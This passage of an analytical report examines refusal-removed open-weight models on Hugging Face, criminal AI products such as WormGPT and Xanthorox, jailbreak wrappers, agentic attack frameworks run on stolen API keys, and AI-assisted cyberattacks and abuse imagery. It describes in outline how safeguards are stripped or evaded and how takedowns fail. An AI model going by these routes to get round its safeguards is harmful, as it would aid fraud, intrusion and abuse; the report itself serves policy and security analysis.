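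A preprint of the same study, which Sokhansanj posted a month earlier, gave 74.1% for the modified models, and 10a Labs still cites that figure. The result probably changed mainly because Sokhansanj replaced the judge, the AI model that decided whether each answer complied. For the later version, Sokhansanj classified 300 answers by hand and compared several possible judges. The preprint's judge agreed with Sokhansanj on whether an answer complied in 89.0% of cases, and its replacement, GPT-5, agreed in 99.7%. Replacing the judge could therefore easily move the result by several points.

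Neither percentage describes all 8,608 repositories. The selection favoured large, recent models. The smallest of the 20 had 14 billion weights, whereas the most common size on Hugging Face was about 8 billion. Many of the 50 requests were "unsafe" only under particular laws. One was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules restrict but most people elsewhere would not consider harmful. The test also measured whether the models answered, not whether a criminal could have used the answers.

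### Automation and Chinese base models

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a developer published a free tool that automates the job. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

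The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. People apparently made the other 155 or so in other ways, well above the earlier total of 89 a month. Some of these may also have come from the tool, because the makers of a fifth of all the originals did not state their method. Wider interest and a better choice of models to modify probably also contributed to the growth.

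More recent counts also show growth. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an American public radio story, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one common modified type in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 in July using a slightly broader set of labels. These numbers depend on how uploaders label their files and probably include copies.

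People have also shifted toward modifying Chinese models. In the first quarter of 2024, only 1% of the new uploads that 10a Labs counted were modified versions of Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, and since then it has stayed between 43% and 51%. Four fifths of these Chinese-based uploads derive from Alibaba's models. Sokhansanj saw the same shift, with Alibaba's share of modified models rising from 16.6% to 32.1% after March 2025.

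10a Labs thinks people use Chinese models because they are good and widely available. Their popularity doesn't show that they are easier to modify. One of the most productive makers took 61% of its base models from Chinese companies, while another took 83% from Western ones, which supports 10a Labs' explanation. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, these makers would have fewer strong models to work with, but they could go back to Western ones.

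### Why deleting a model seldom removes it

A modified model usually reaches its users in several steps. The maker uploads a full-size version. Someone else downloads it, compresses it, converts it to a format that home computers can run, and uploads that version from a different account. Other people then copy it to other sites or add it to the library of a program for running models at home. Each copy works without the others, so deleting the original doesn't affect the rest. Anyone who saved a copy can upload it again.

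10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original model, but the copies were unevenly distributed. One maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals averaged fewer than two. Some originals may have had no copies, and those models could disappear from the site if their makers deleted them.

Modified models and their compressed copies mostly come from different people, and only 24% of makers publish both. Most makers (61%) have produced only one model, whereas three accounts produced 52% of the copies. One of those accounts takes requests from the public and has received about 3,000.

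These three accounts published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, or 4,205 of the 8,164 in the study. If Hugging Face deleted them all, 3,959 would remain, slightly more than one for each original. The site would lose about half its copies but far fewer than half its modified models, because most of the originals would still be there and other people could compress them again. Users might have to search longer or accept a less convenient format.

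The account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs does not explain why. The loss of even this very large account left most of the supply in place: 7,228 copies, or 89% of the total. 10a Labs writes that the account's copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, but it did not count how many of the 936 models people can still download.

Lin and colleagues have better evidence of copying between sites. They searched five other platforms for the models they had found and located 3,826 of them, or 33%. Deleting those models from Hugging Face would not have removed them from the internet. The search used the original account and model names, so it would have missed renamed copies.

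Downloads may be a better measure of a takedown than the number of files removed, because people download some models far more than others. Sokhansanj found that models from the top 20 accounts received 85.8% of downloads, and those from the top five received 60.6%. Removing a few popular accounts could therefore inconvenience many users, at least for a while, but it could also remove a lot of harmless material. The account with 364 copies of modified models hosts more than 26,000 models, so deleting it would remove about 70 other models for each modified one.

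It is less clear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that they received only 10.1% of downloads, which would make them less important than 10a Labs suggests. But the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest copier received 21.5% of downloads in the same data. If that account mostly publishes compressed files, the two figures can hardly both be right. The 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj treated models with no stated format as uncompressed.

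Automation makes deletion even less effective, because someone who can't find a modified model can make a new one from the published original, sometimes within minutes. The developer of the automated tool told public radio that he is working to keep the tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face start removing modified models. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face has taken down at least one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others have stayed up.

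### What people build with them

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Sokhansanj counted 43 million downloads for the whole collection, not much more than the 38 million for a single popular Alibaba model. One person may download the same model many times, and nobody can see what happens to it afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked at published software that uses modified models.

10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each. GPT-5 classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 were ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

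10a Labs' definition of malicious covers software for hacking, fraud or malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", so the 25% is not a crime rate. The study lists 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications were something else. A publicly available program may also have no users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

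Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure. Two security professionals reviewed the applications the team had found on GitHub and judged only 14 of 229, or 6%, to be built for malicious services. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, not hacking. The gap between 6% and 25% may come from different definitions, from using human reviewers instead of an AI model, or from a real change between 2025 and 2026. Without a sample classified by both teams, it is impossible to tell which matters most.

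The number of new applications seems to depend more on convenience than on how many models exist. It rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs connects the rise with the growth of one program for running models at home, which lets users download modified models from a built-in library. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that program, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models, available in the library by default, powers 30% of the applications. A decision by the operators of such a library could therefore affect more software than removing hundreds of obscure uploads.

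There is little direct evidence that modified models have been used in crimes. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that referred to models from their collection. Public radio reported on a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that people with harmful aims know about modified models, but not how many have used one successfully. An attacker who runs a model at home has no reason to publish the software or discuss it.

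### Lawful uses and open sales

People have ordinary reasons to want a modified model, so uploading one is not in itself evidence of a crime. Security testers need to write working attacks to test a client's defences, and a cautious model may refuse to help. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told public radio that police could use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks. AI developers make them for safety tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Models also refuse some requests from novelists and from adults who enjoy erotic role-play, and role-play is one of the most common purposes listed by makers of modified models.

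Privacy is a weaker reason for using a modified model. Someone who wants to keep medical or legal documents away from an AI company can do so by running an unmodified model at home. Removing the refusals helps only if the documents contain material that triggers them, such as the details of a violent crime.

The developer of the automated tool compares AI models to search engines, says that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and fears that allowing only the powerful to have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". This broader argument supports distributing modified models widely, whatever any particular user wants them for. Hunter is more worried that some of these models respond enthusiastically when a user proposes an attack and might encourage someone who is isolated.

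Some companies sell modified models openly. 10a Labs describes one that offers 144 models through its API, including well-known commercial ones and several advertised as uncensored. One of those advertised as uncensored costs $0.20 per million input tokens. The company also paid the maker of a popular modified family to produce a model for it. Volunteers then made 73 versions of that model, mostly compressed ones, and published them on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 projects use the company's API or the model it commissioned, including chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a notorious criminal chatbot.

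Another start-up began selling a modified version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, weeks after Z.ai published the original. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company offers it for offensive security work and testing other AI systems, apparently to developers annoyed by the caution of models such as Claude Fable 5. The company says the model still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

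Companies that sell modified models can filter requests and close accounts, like any other host, but doing so is largely up to them. A criminal who wants to leave no trace has reason to prefer a free copy.

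## Criminal AI tools and what is inside them

Some sellers advertise AI specifically for crime. Here, a criminal AI tool means a product that someone sells or shares for crime and that contains or connects to an AI model. The buyer usually sees only a chat window or a Telegram bot and can't tell which model it uses. But the model affects how useful the answers are, which safeguards still work and who could shut the product down.

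### Four kinds of product

Many criminal AI tools are wrappers around a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The seller buys or steals access to the model and adds a jailbreak. When the provider fixes the weakness the jailbreak exploits, the seller has to find new wording, so buyers are partly paying for maintenance.

Other sellers run an open-weight model, often modified, on machines they control, although buyers could download a similar model for free.

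A model trained for crime would be one the seller built from scratch, using material chosen for that purpose. Training a public model a little further on malware or scam letters is much cheaper, and the result is still mostly the public model.

Some products are simply frauds on the buyer. The seller takes the money and delivers nothing, or delivers an ordinary chatbot that still refuses.

| Kind of product | What could stop it working | Example |
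|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around a hosted model | The provider cancels the key, blocks the jailbreak or retires the model | Evil-GPT, 2023 |
| Repackaged open-weight model | The seller or the seller's host shuts down the machines | The original WormGPT, 2023 |
| Model trained from scratch for crime | The same | Advertised, but none verified |
| Fraud on the buyer | Buyers warn each other | Sellers who took researchers' payments and sent nothing |

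Lawful security software is not counted here as a criminal AI tool, even when criminals use it. Security testers use AI to look for weaknesses in the systems of clients who have agreed to it, and an attacker can run the same software against someone who hasn't. Lawful and criminal products can be hard to tell apart, because sellers on criminal forums also describe their products as tools for penetration testing, which means authorised attempts to break into a system. Where sellers advertise and what they promise are often better guides than what the software does.

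Some malware sends requests to an AI model from the victim's computer while it runs. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro, lists five such programs known by the end of 2025. One of them sent requests to a model hosted on Hugging Face for code to search infected machines. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked that program to Russian military hackers with moderate confidence.

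Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that this technique will become common. If a provider cancels the malware's key, every copy that uses that key stops working. Malware that brings its own model has to download more than 10 GB, which a victim may notice. The model may also write different code on each machine, and some of it won't work. Attackers can send the malware a new key, as the operators of the Android malware described earlier could, but the provider can then look for the malware's requests instead.

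### WormGPT

WormGPT, the best-known criminal AI tool, lasted about six weeks. *WormGPT* (2026), a history by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, dates the tool's first advertisement to 28 June 2023, on a hacking forum. Ciancaglini and Sancho put the launch in March, but SOCRadar reproduces the June post. A subscription cost roughly €60 to €100 a month.

The maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023), a blog about cybercrime, that the service ran on GPT-J 6B, a public model from 2021 with about six billion weights, small enough to run on a home computer. He claimed to have trained it further on data that included malware and phishing templates. But he said it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", apart from its large dataset.

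Security companies helped make WormGPT famous. In July 2023 one of them, SlashNext, asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and described the result as "remarkably persuasive". Unit 42 traces WormGPT's notoriety to tests by security researchers, and SOCRadar says more than a hundred news outlets covered the product.

The maker then began adding restrictions. He told Krebs on Security that he had blocked requests about ransomware, kidnapping and financial crime, among other subjects. But in late July he was still promising forum customers malware that most antivirus programs would miss. Krebs on Security published the interview on 8 August, and the maker closed WormGPT the same day.

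Other sellers took advantage of the publicity. The day after the closure, one was advertising Evil-GPT as the best alternative, for ten dollars. SOCRadar also describes two later products sold as WormGPT, which researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined. Neither seller had trained a new model. The product from October 2024 ran on Mistral's model Mixtral, and the one from February 2025 passed requests to xAI's model Grok.

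Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by another security company, calls the name a "generic dark-web trademark" and finds that the current versions share no code with the original. The operators of one website that uses the name are looking for investors and claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 of them. Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of that claim.

SOCRadar bought one of the current products with cryptocurrency in 2026 and received access through a Telegram bot within an hour. The bot complied with all the requests that SOCRadar describes. It wrote a keylogger that resembled code already on the web, a working imitation of Google's login page, and ransomware that hardly worked. SOCRadar called the experience "mediocre at best", though a beginner could still use the login page.

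### What researchers found inside

*Malla* (2024), the most thorough study of the contents of criminal AI tools, covers the first wave of products. Lin, Liao and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine criminal markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 were for malicious AI services, and these advertised 14 different services. Three of the four researchers later took part in the count of 11,598 uncensored models.

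The study also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where people can publish their own chatbots. These free projects make up most of the study's total of 212. A suspicious-looking chatbot was counted if it gave at least one usable answer to a harmful request in three tries, which is a fairly low bar.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for three others, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, but the sellers sent nothing and had apparently defrauded them. Another seller became suspicious and refused to sell.

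Four of the nine services, including Evil-GPT, certainly ran on OpenAI's models. Another claimed to use an uncensored model with its own name, which was traced to a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Two services were good at writing malicious code that ran and escaped detection, but most did badly at building fake websites.

This dependence on OpenAI made the products fragile. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the nine services stopped working. By March only four still worked, but 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so anyone counting advertisements would have greatly overestimated the number of working products.

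The models in the study are now obsolete, but later surveys of criminal tools describe similar contents. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-made models on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025. The market had settled around a few established sellers, most of whom offered jailbroken access to commercial models. In June 2026 Rapid7 concluded that most sellers rely on jailbreaks, wrappers or public models they have trained further. It described many of the smaller brands as short-lived rebrandings, some of them scams. Rapid7 doesn't say how many products it examined, so its survey is better evidence that these kinds of products exist than of how common each kind is.

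Some sellers still claim to have trained their own model. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), another security company's account of criminal forums, describes a service whose seller says its model was trained from scratch and has no concept of harm. The service offers 50 free requests, then charges from $8 a month. Trellix could not verify the claim, and the price makes it doubtful. A thousand subscribers at $8 would bring in $96,000 a year, far too little to train a model that could compete with the public ones.

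The seller of Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what he described as an uncensored model running on his own machines. The researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that the service instead sent requests to one or more mainstream models, from companies such as Google, through channels that hid the source of the answers.

Google's researchers also found that Xanthorox, though advertised as purpose-built for attacks, combined public models, including Gemini, with existing open-source software, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This is one of the better-supported findings about any criminal AI tool, because Google can see requests that reach Gemini, and Trend Micro, a separate company, reached a similar conclusion by examining the product from outside.

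Because the claim was false, buyers probably got a stronger model than advertised, but less secrecy. Ciancaglini and Sancho think that no uncensored model available for download is as powerful as the version of Gemini behind Xanthorox. At least some requests went to Google, even when the buyer believed that no AI company could see them.

Many people pay for these products even though free models would do, probably because they don't know how to set one up. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a study of criminal forums, reports an apparent knowledge gap among buyers, who ask each other for help with basics such as setup and access. In the later study of modified models, Lin and colleagues found experienced forum users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. If that knowledge spreads, sellers won't be able to charge as much for repackaged public models.

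### From chatbots to attack frameworks

An agentic attack framework is software that lets a model run hacking tools in sequence with little human direction, whereas a chatbot produces text that its user still has to act on. The framework gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model chooses a tool, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget. The tool described earlier that tried to use Symantec's decoy was an agentic attack framework.

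In October 2026 the security company Bitsight reported on a scanning framework for sale on a restricted criminal forum. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the product contains no model. The buyer supplies a list of targets, a spending limit and stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google API keys, whose owners pay for the scans.

Someone who sells a wrapper has to keep finding access to a model and pay for heavy use. The seller avoids both problems if buyers bring their own keys. If a provider cancels a key, it interrupts only one customer's scans. A new model may also improve the product with little work from the seller, as soon as buyers can get keys for it.

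Pogorelec writes that the set-up gets around the provider's safety training. Stolen keys alone can't do that, so the product may also use a jailbreak or disguise its scans as authorised tests.

The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned computers, an average of more than five each. Bitsight could not verify these numbers. They also don't show how many of the computers an attacker could have broken into, since security scanners commonly report minor problems, such as outdated software, along with serious ones. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. Bitsight also expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for such scanners.

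Frameworks, the software that puts a model to work, changed the market by giving sellers something to offer besides a model that doesn't refuse. By 2026, buyers could get a capable model by stealing access, buying it from a reseller or downloading one, but the framework was harder to replace than the model. Check Point Research, part of another security company, reports that criminals can now buy attack platforms with the choice of model, the jailbreak and the delivery of the attack built in. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a similar shift in fraud, where criminals trade prompts, tools and access instead of developing models.

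Some frameworks also run entirely on the buyer's own machines. Trellix describes one that supposedly takes the name of a target's website and returns a complete attack plan. If it works as advertised, buyers can keep using it after the seller disappears. Trellix could not check how well the plans work. An advertisement for what may be the framework's successor, which costs $100 a month, warns customers that they will need skill to do serious work with it.

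Discussion on criminal forums has moved in the same direction. Bitsight compared thousands of posts on 16 forums between February and August 2026. Mentions of AI agents and two related technologies rose by 67%, while mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell by 8.7%. Mentions of open-weight models also rose sharply, and some forum members were themselves removing the models' refusals. The fall in chatbot mentions is small, so it suggests interest in these chatbots has stopped growing, not that the products are disappearing.

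A more cautious Rapid7 report in June found that attackers had not adopted fully autonomous hacking systems as quickly as expected and mainly used AI to speed up routine work such as writing phishing messages, translating and sorting stolen data. The two reports don't conflict, because interest in frameworks could grow quickly while most criminals still wanted help writing messages and code. Rapid7's report also came five months before Google announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

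### What forum counts measure

The figures that suggest the fastest growth are counts of posts. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, analysed 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five specialised markets. Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, an increase of more than 3,800%.

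That percentage is large mostly because the starting number was very low. A total of 1,486 posts in a month across 102 channels, forums and markets is about 15 each, or one every two days. A few sellers with automated accounts could produce that many. Halcyon found that sellers use Telegram bots to run their shops and advertise in several places at once, so they can keep trading if one closes. The same product may therefore be counted many times.

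Halcyon's categories are also wider than criminal AI tools in the sense used here, because they include face and voice fakes, automated call centres and stolen accounts for ordinary AI services. Most of the offers were for jailbroken and stolen services, with prices starting at ten cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. A large part of the increase could therefore come from sales of access, although Muncaster does not give the figures by category.

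Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, found more than 6 million mentions of illicit AI use in the same December, up from 362,000 in November, according to HSToday's *2026 Global Threat Intelligence Report Highlights Rise in Agentic AI Cybercrime*. This is about 158,000 times Halcyon's count of 38. The companies clearly searched different places for different things, so the counts depend heavily on method, and neither can be the size of the market.

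A mention may be an advertisement, a question, a complaint about a fraud or a copied news story. Even a real change in discussion may not reflect a change in crime. On the forums that Bitsight studied, mentions of ransomware fell by 49% in six months. Takedowns and a move to closed channels probably explain part of that fall, so it does not mean that ransomware attacks halved.

WormGPT is one of the few criminal AI tools whose publicity can be compared with its sales. In *WormGPT*, Dissent (2023) relayed a report that the tool's Telegram channel had gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week. A few weeks later, its maker told Krebs on Security that about 200 customers had paid, which is about 4% of the reported subscriber count. Lin and colleagues traced only 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two of its cryptocurrency addresses, although customers may have paid in other ways.

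Those payments arrived between 20 July and 12 September 2023, so some may have come after the service closed. The website selling WormGPT was still online in June 2024. The income traced to WormGPT, the most famous criminal AI tool, was less than a third of what some victims of LLMjacking lose in a day.

Sellers have reason to exaggerate. A large following makes a product look trustworthy, and claiming to have a special model helps to justify charging $300 a month for access to Gemini. Security companies also benefit from alarm, which attracts press coverage and customers. The Halcyon executive who presented the count also recommended AI-based protection, and SOCRadar's history of WormGPT ends with an advertisement for the company's own AI agents. Both groups therefore have little reason to look for lower figures, though this doesn't make their figures false.

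Security companies can raise an alarm too early, even in good faith. In August 2025, ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used an AI model to write its own code. Two days later, researchers at New York University published a paper about their own experimental ransomware, which was the same program.

Public counts can also be too low. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, but that much of the tooling had since disappeared from public view. According to the article, criminals were privately running models that don't refuse requests. If skilled users stop buying and discussing products on open forums, the counts could fall while the use of AI in crime increases.

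Records of what attackers do are better evidence, though much harder to get. Talos, Cisco's security research team, collected logs of requests from attackers' machines. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that these attackers were using mainstream products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The sample covers only attackers whose machines Talos could observe, so it may overrepresent careless ones. But at least some active criminals evidently see no need for a product made for crime.

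## What access without safeguards adds to an attacker's abilities

Attackers have several ways to get AI models with fewer safeguards. Whether this makes them more dangerous is a separate question, and the case that it does rests on four premises:

1. Access: attackers can get a model that will do the work.
2. Capability: the model is good enough at the work.
3. Added ability: the attackers could not do as well without it.
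4. Harm: the added ability leads to real damage.

If any premise fails, the missing safeguards make little difference. A scammer whose modified model writes clumsy letters has access to a model, but not a capable one. A skilled hacker may have access to a capable model but gain nothing from it, because he would have broken in just as quickly alone. How well the premises hold depends heavily on the type of harm, so cyberattacks, sexual images and biological weapons need to be considered separately.

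### What governments have seen of AI-assisted attacks

In a forecast to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks therefore more frequent and intense. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not seen one when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November.

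Three weeks later, in a post of 24 November titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It linked the lower cost of attacks largely to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is official support for the access premise and covers two of the routes described earlier, though the NCSC did not say which route attackers use more.

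The two November statements can both be true. The first was about whether attacks had risen along with the large increase in newly discovered flaws. The second was about attacks that used AI, which could multiply from a low starting point without changing the total much. Victims also often take weeks to notice a break-in, so the agency probably knew more about September at the end of November than at the beginning. Martin gives no number of incidents, so it is hard to tell how large a "marked" rise is.

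American agencies soon reported something similar. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had affected.

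In a public warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI said the campaigns had been under way since at least October and had targets around the world, including government and law enforcement. It described them as part of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests.

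The best-documented single case is an attack on the European Commission. The Commission noticed the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack four weeks later, calling it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had itself taken several services offline as a precaution. It knew of no ransom demand.

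On 23 November the Commission also warned users of its EU Academy website that the attackers had taken personal data, including names and email addresses. A spokesperson declined to say whether the campaign was under control, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity service had written on 4 November that someone had "highly likely" used a publicly available attack framework against the institutions it protects, but it did not confirm an attack on the Commission.

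This case supports the harm premise, since an institution lost data and the use of important systems. It provides less evidence about how the attackers obtained the AI. A framework can usually work with several models, so identifying the framework does not show whether the attackers used a downloaded model, a stolen key or an ordinary account. People outside the investigation also cannot tell whether the group would have broken in without AI.

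### New ability, or more speed for less money

According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses in these incidents, and the AI agents ran tools that a typical attacker already had. CISA likewise found that the frameworks did not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Both agencies describe gains in speed and scale. But the NCSC also calls the combined effect "an uplift in capability", which seems to contradict its point about old tools and weaknesses.

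Whether the framework adds a capability depends on who uses it. It lets a beginner take steps they could not take before. It lets an expert take familiar steps faster, which can make otherwise impractical attacks practical. Suppose that one organisation in 50 has left a usable key somewhere on the internet, and that a skilled intruder needs two days to search each organisation thoroughly. The intruder finds a way in once every 100 days on average. Software that searches 50 organisations a day finds one every day, so the same technique, used against the same weakness, produces 100 times as many victims.

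Automation also changes which weaknesses matter. The FBI warns that AI-enabled attacks quickly link several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Defenders have tended to put off fixing such mistakes because few attackers had the patience to try all the combinations. According to the NCSC, AI attack frameworks search exhaustively and learn from failures immediately, so they can find in minutes a key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

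Open-weight models make this labour cheaper still. AISI compared costs for two pairs of models, using hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These figures are calculated from the developers' advertised prices. As with discounted access, the saving matters most for attacks that usually fail.

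Whether easier attempts cause more damage depends on how well the victims are protected. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It also says the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, though their makers could change that. On this evidence, the added harm falls mainly on the many organisations with old systems, slow updates or forgotten accounts. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* cites an NCSC assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale.

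*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* is the NCSC's formal assessment of the period to 2028. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that by then someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, and it expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations. It thinks China is probably the best equipped to attack such infrastructure with AI, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects attackers' goals to stay much the same. The agency has access to classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all the reasons for its judgements.

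NCSC officials have differed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In September Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued that AI favours attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet give automated systems as much freedom. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the networks and can change them. Both views can be right if defenders need time to use that advantage. Attackers can't stop a company from rebuilding its network, but they can start using a new model the day it appears.

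### What the newest hosted models can do

The attacks reported in November involved known weaknesses. Tests of the newest hosted models suggest that attacks will not stay limited to these. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, no deliberately planted way in.

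AISI spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

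That is closer to a new ability than anything in the November incidents. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, but an attacker who opens an account or steals a key gets the public version, with its safeguards on. The test is therefore evidence of what these models can do without safeguards, but not of whether attackers can get that kind of access. An attacker would also need a jailbreak that kept working for hours, or the credentials of a customer with looser restrictions.

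The test was also easier than a real attack because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start. An easily detected intruder might not get 15 hours in a company that monitors its systems. But many companies don't monitor theirs closely, and some of the November victims were slow to respond to attacks that used weaker tools.

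### Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

Access to a model without safeguards leads to harm much more directly with sexual images than with hacking. A hacker still has to get past a defender after the model has helped, but making a sexual image of a real person does most or all of the harm, and sharing the image makes it worse. In Britain, as in many other countries, making such an image of a child is itself a crime.

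The access and capability premises have been true for years. Anyone has been able to download open-weight image generators since 2022, and some run on a single home graphics card. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, reported that users of one dark web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

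Small, old models are enough because an image only has to look real to a person, and that standard does not rise over time. Once a downloadable model had met it, further progress in hosted models no longer mattered much to offenders. Hacking is different because defenders keep repairing flaws, so attackers need better tools to find new ones. The lead of the best hosted models may therefore give defenders of computer networks some time, but it does not protect the people in these images.

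Video partly fits this pattern, but with a delay. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The rise looks steep partly because the 2024 count was so small, and the IWF can count only what it finds or what others report. But a jump this large is hard to explain by better searching alone. It is consistent with the technology becoming good enough to produce still images first and video later.

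AI without safeguards also adds to attackers' abilities here. People could fake photographs long before AI, but doing so convincingly took skill and hours of work. Now a schoolchild can make a convincing fake of a classmate, and one person can make thousands of images. As with the attack frameworks, reducing the skill and time required creates many new victims.

Safeguards on hosted models still affect how many people make sexualised images with AI. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's hosted model Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Users did not have to steal a key or install anything. Many would probably not have set up a model at home, so refusals by Grok would have prevented a good deal of harm, even though determined offenders could still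 have run their own model.

### Biological weapons

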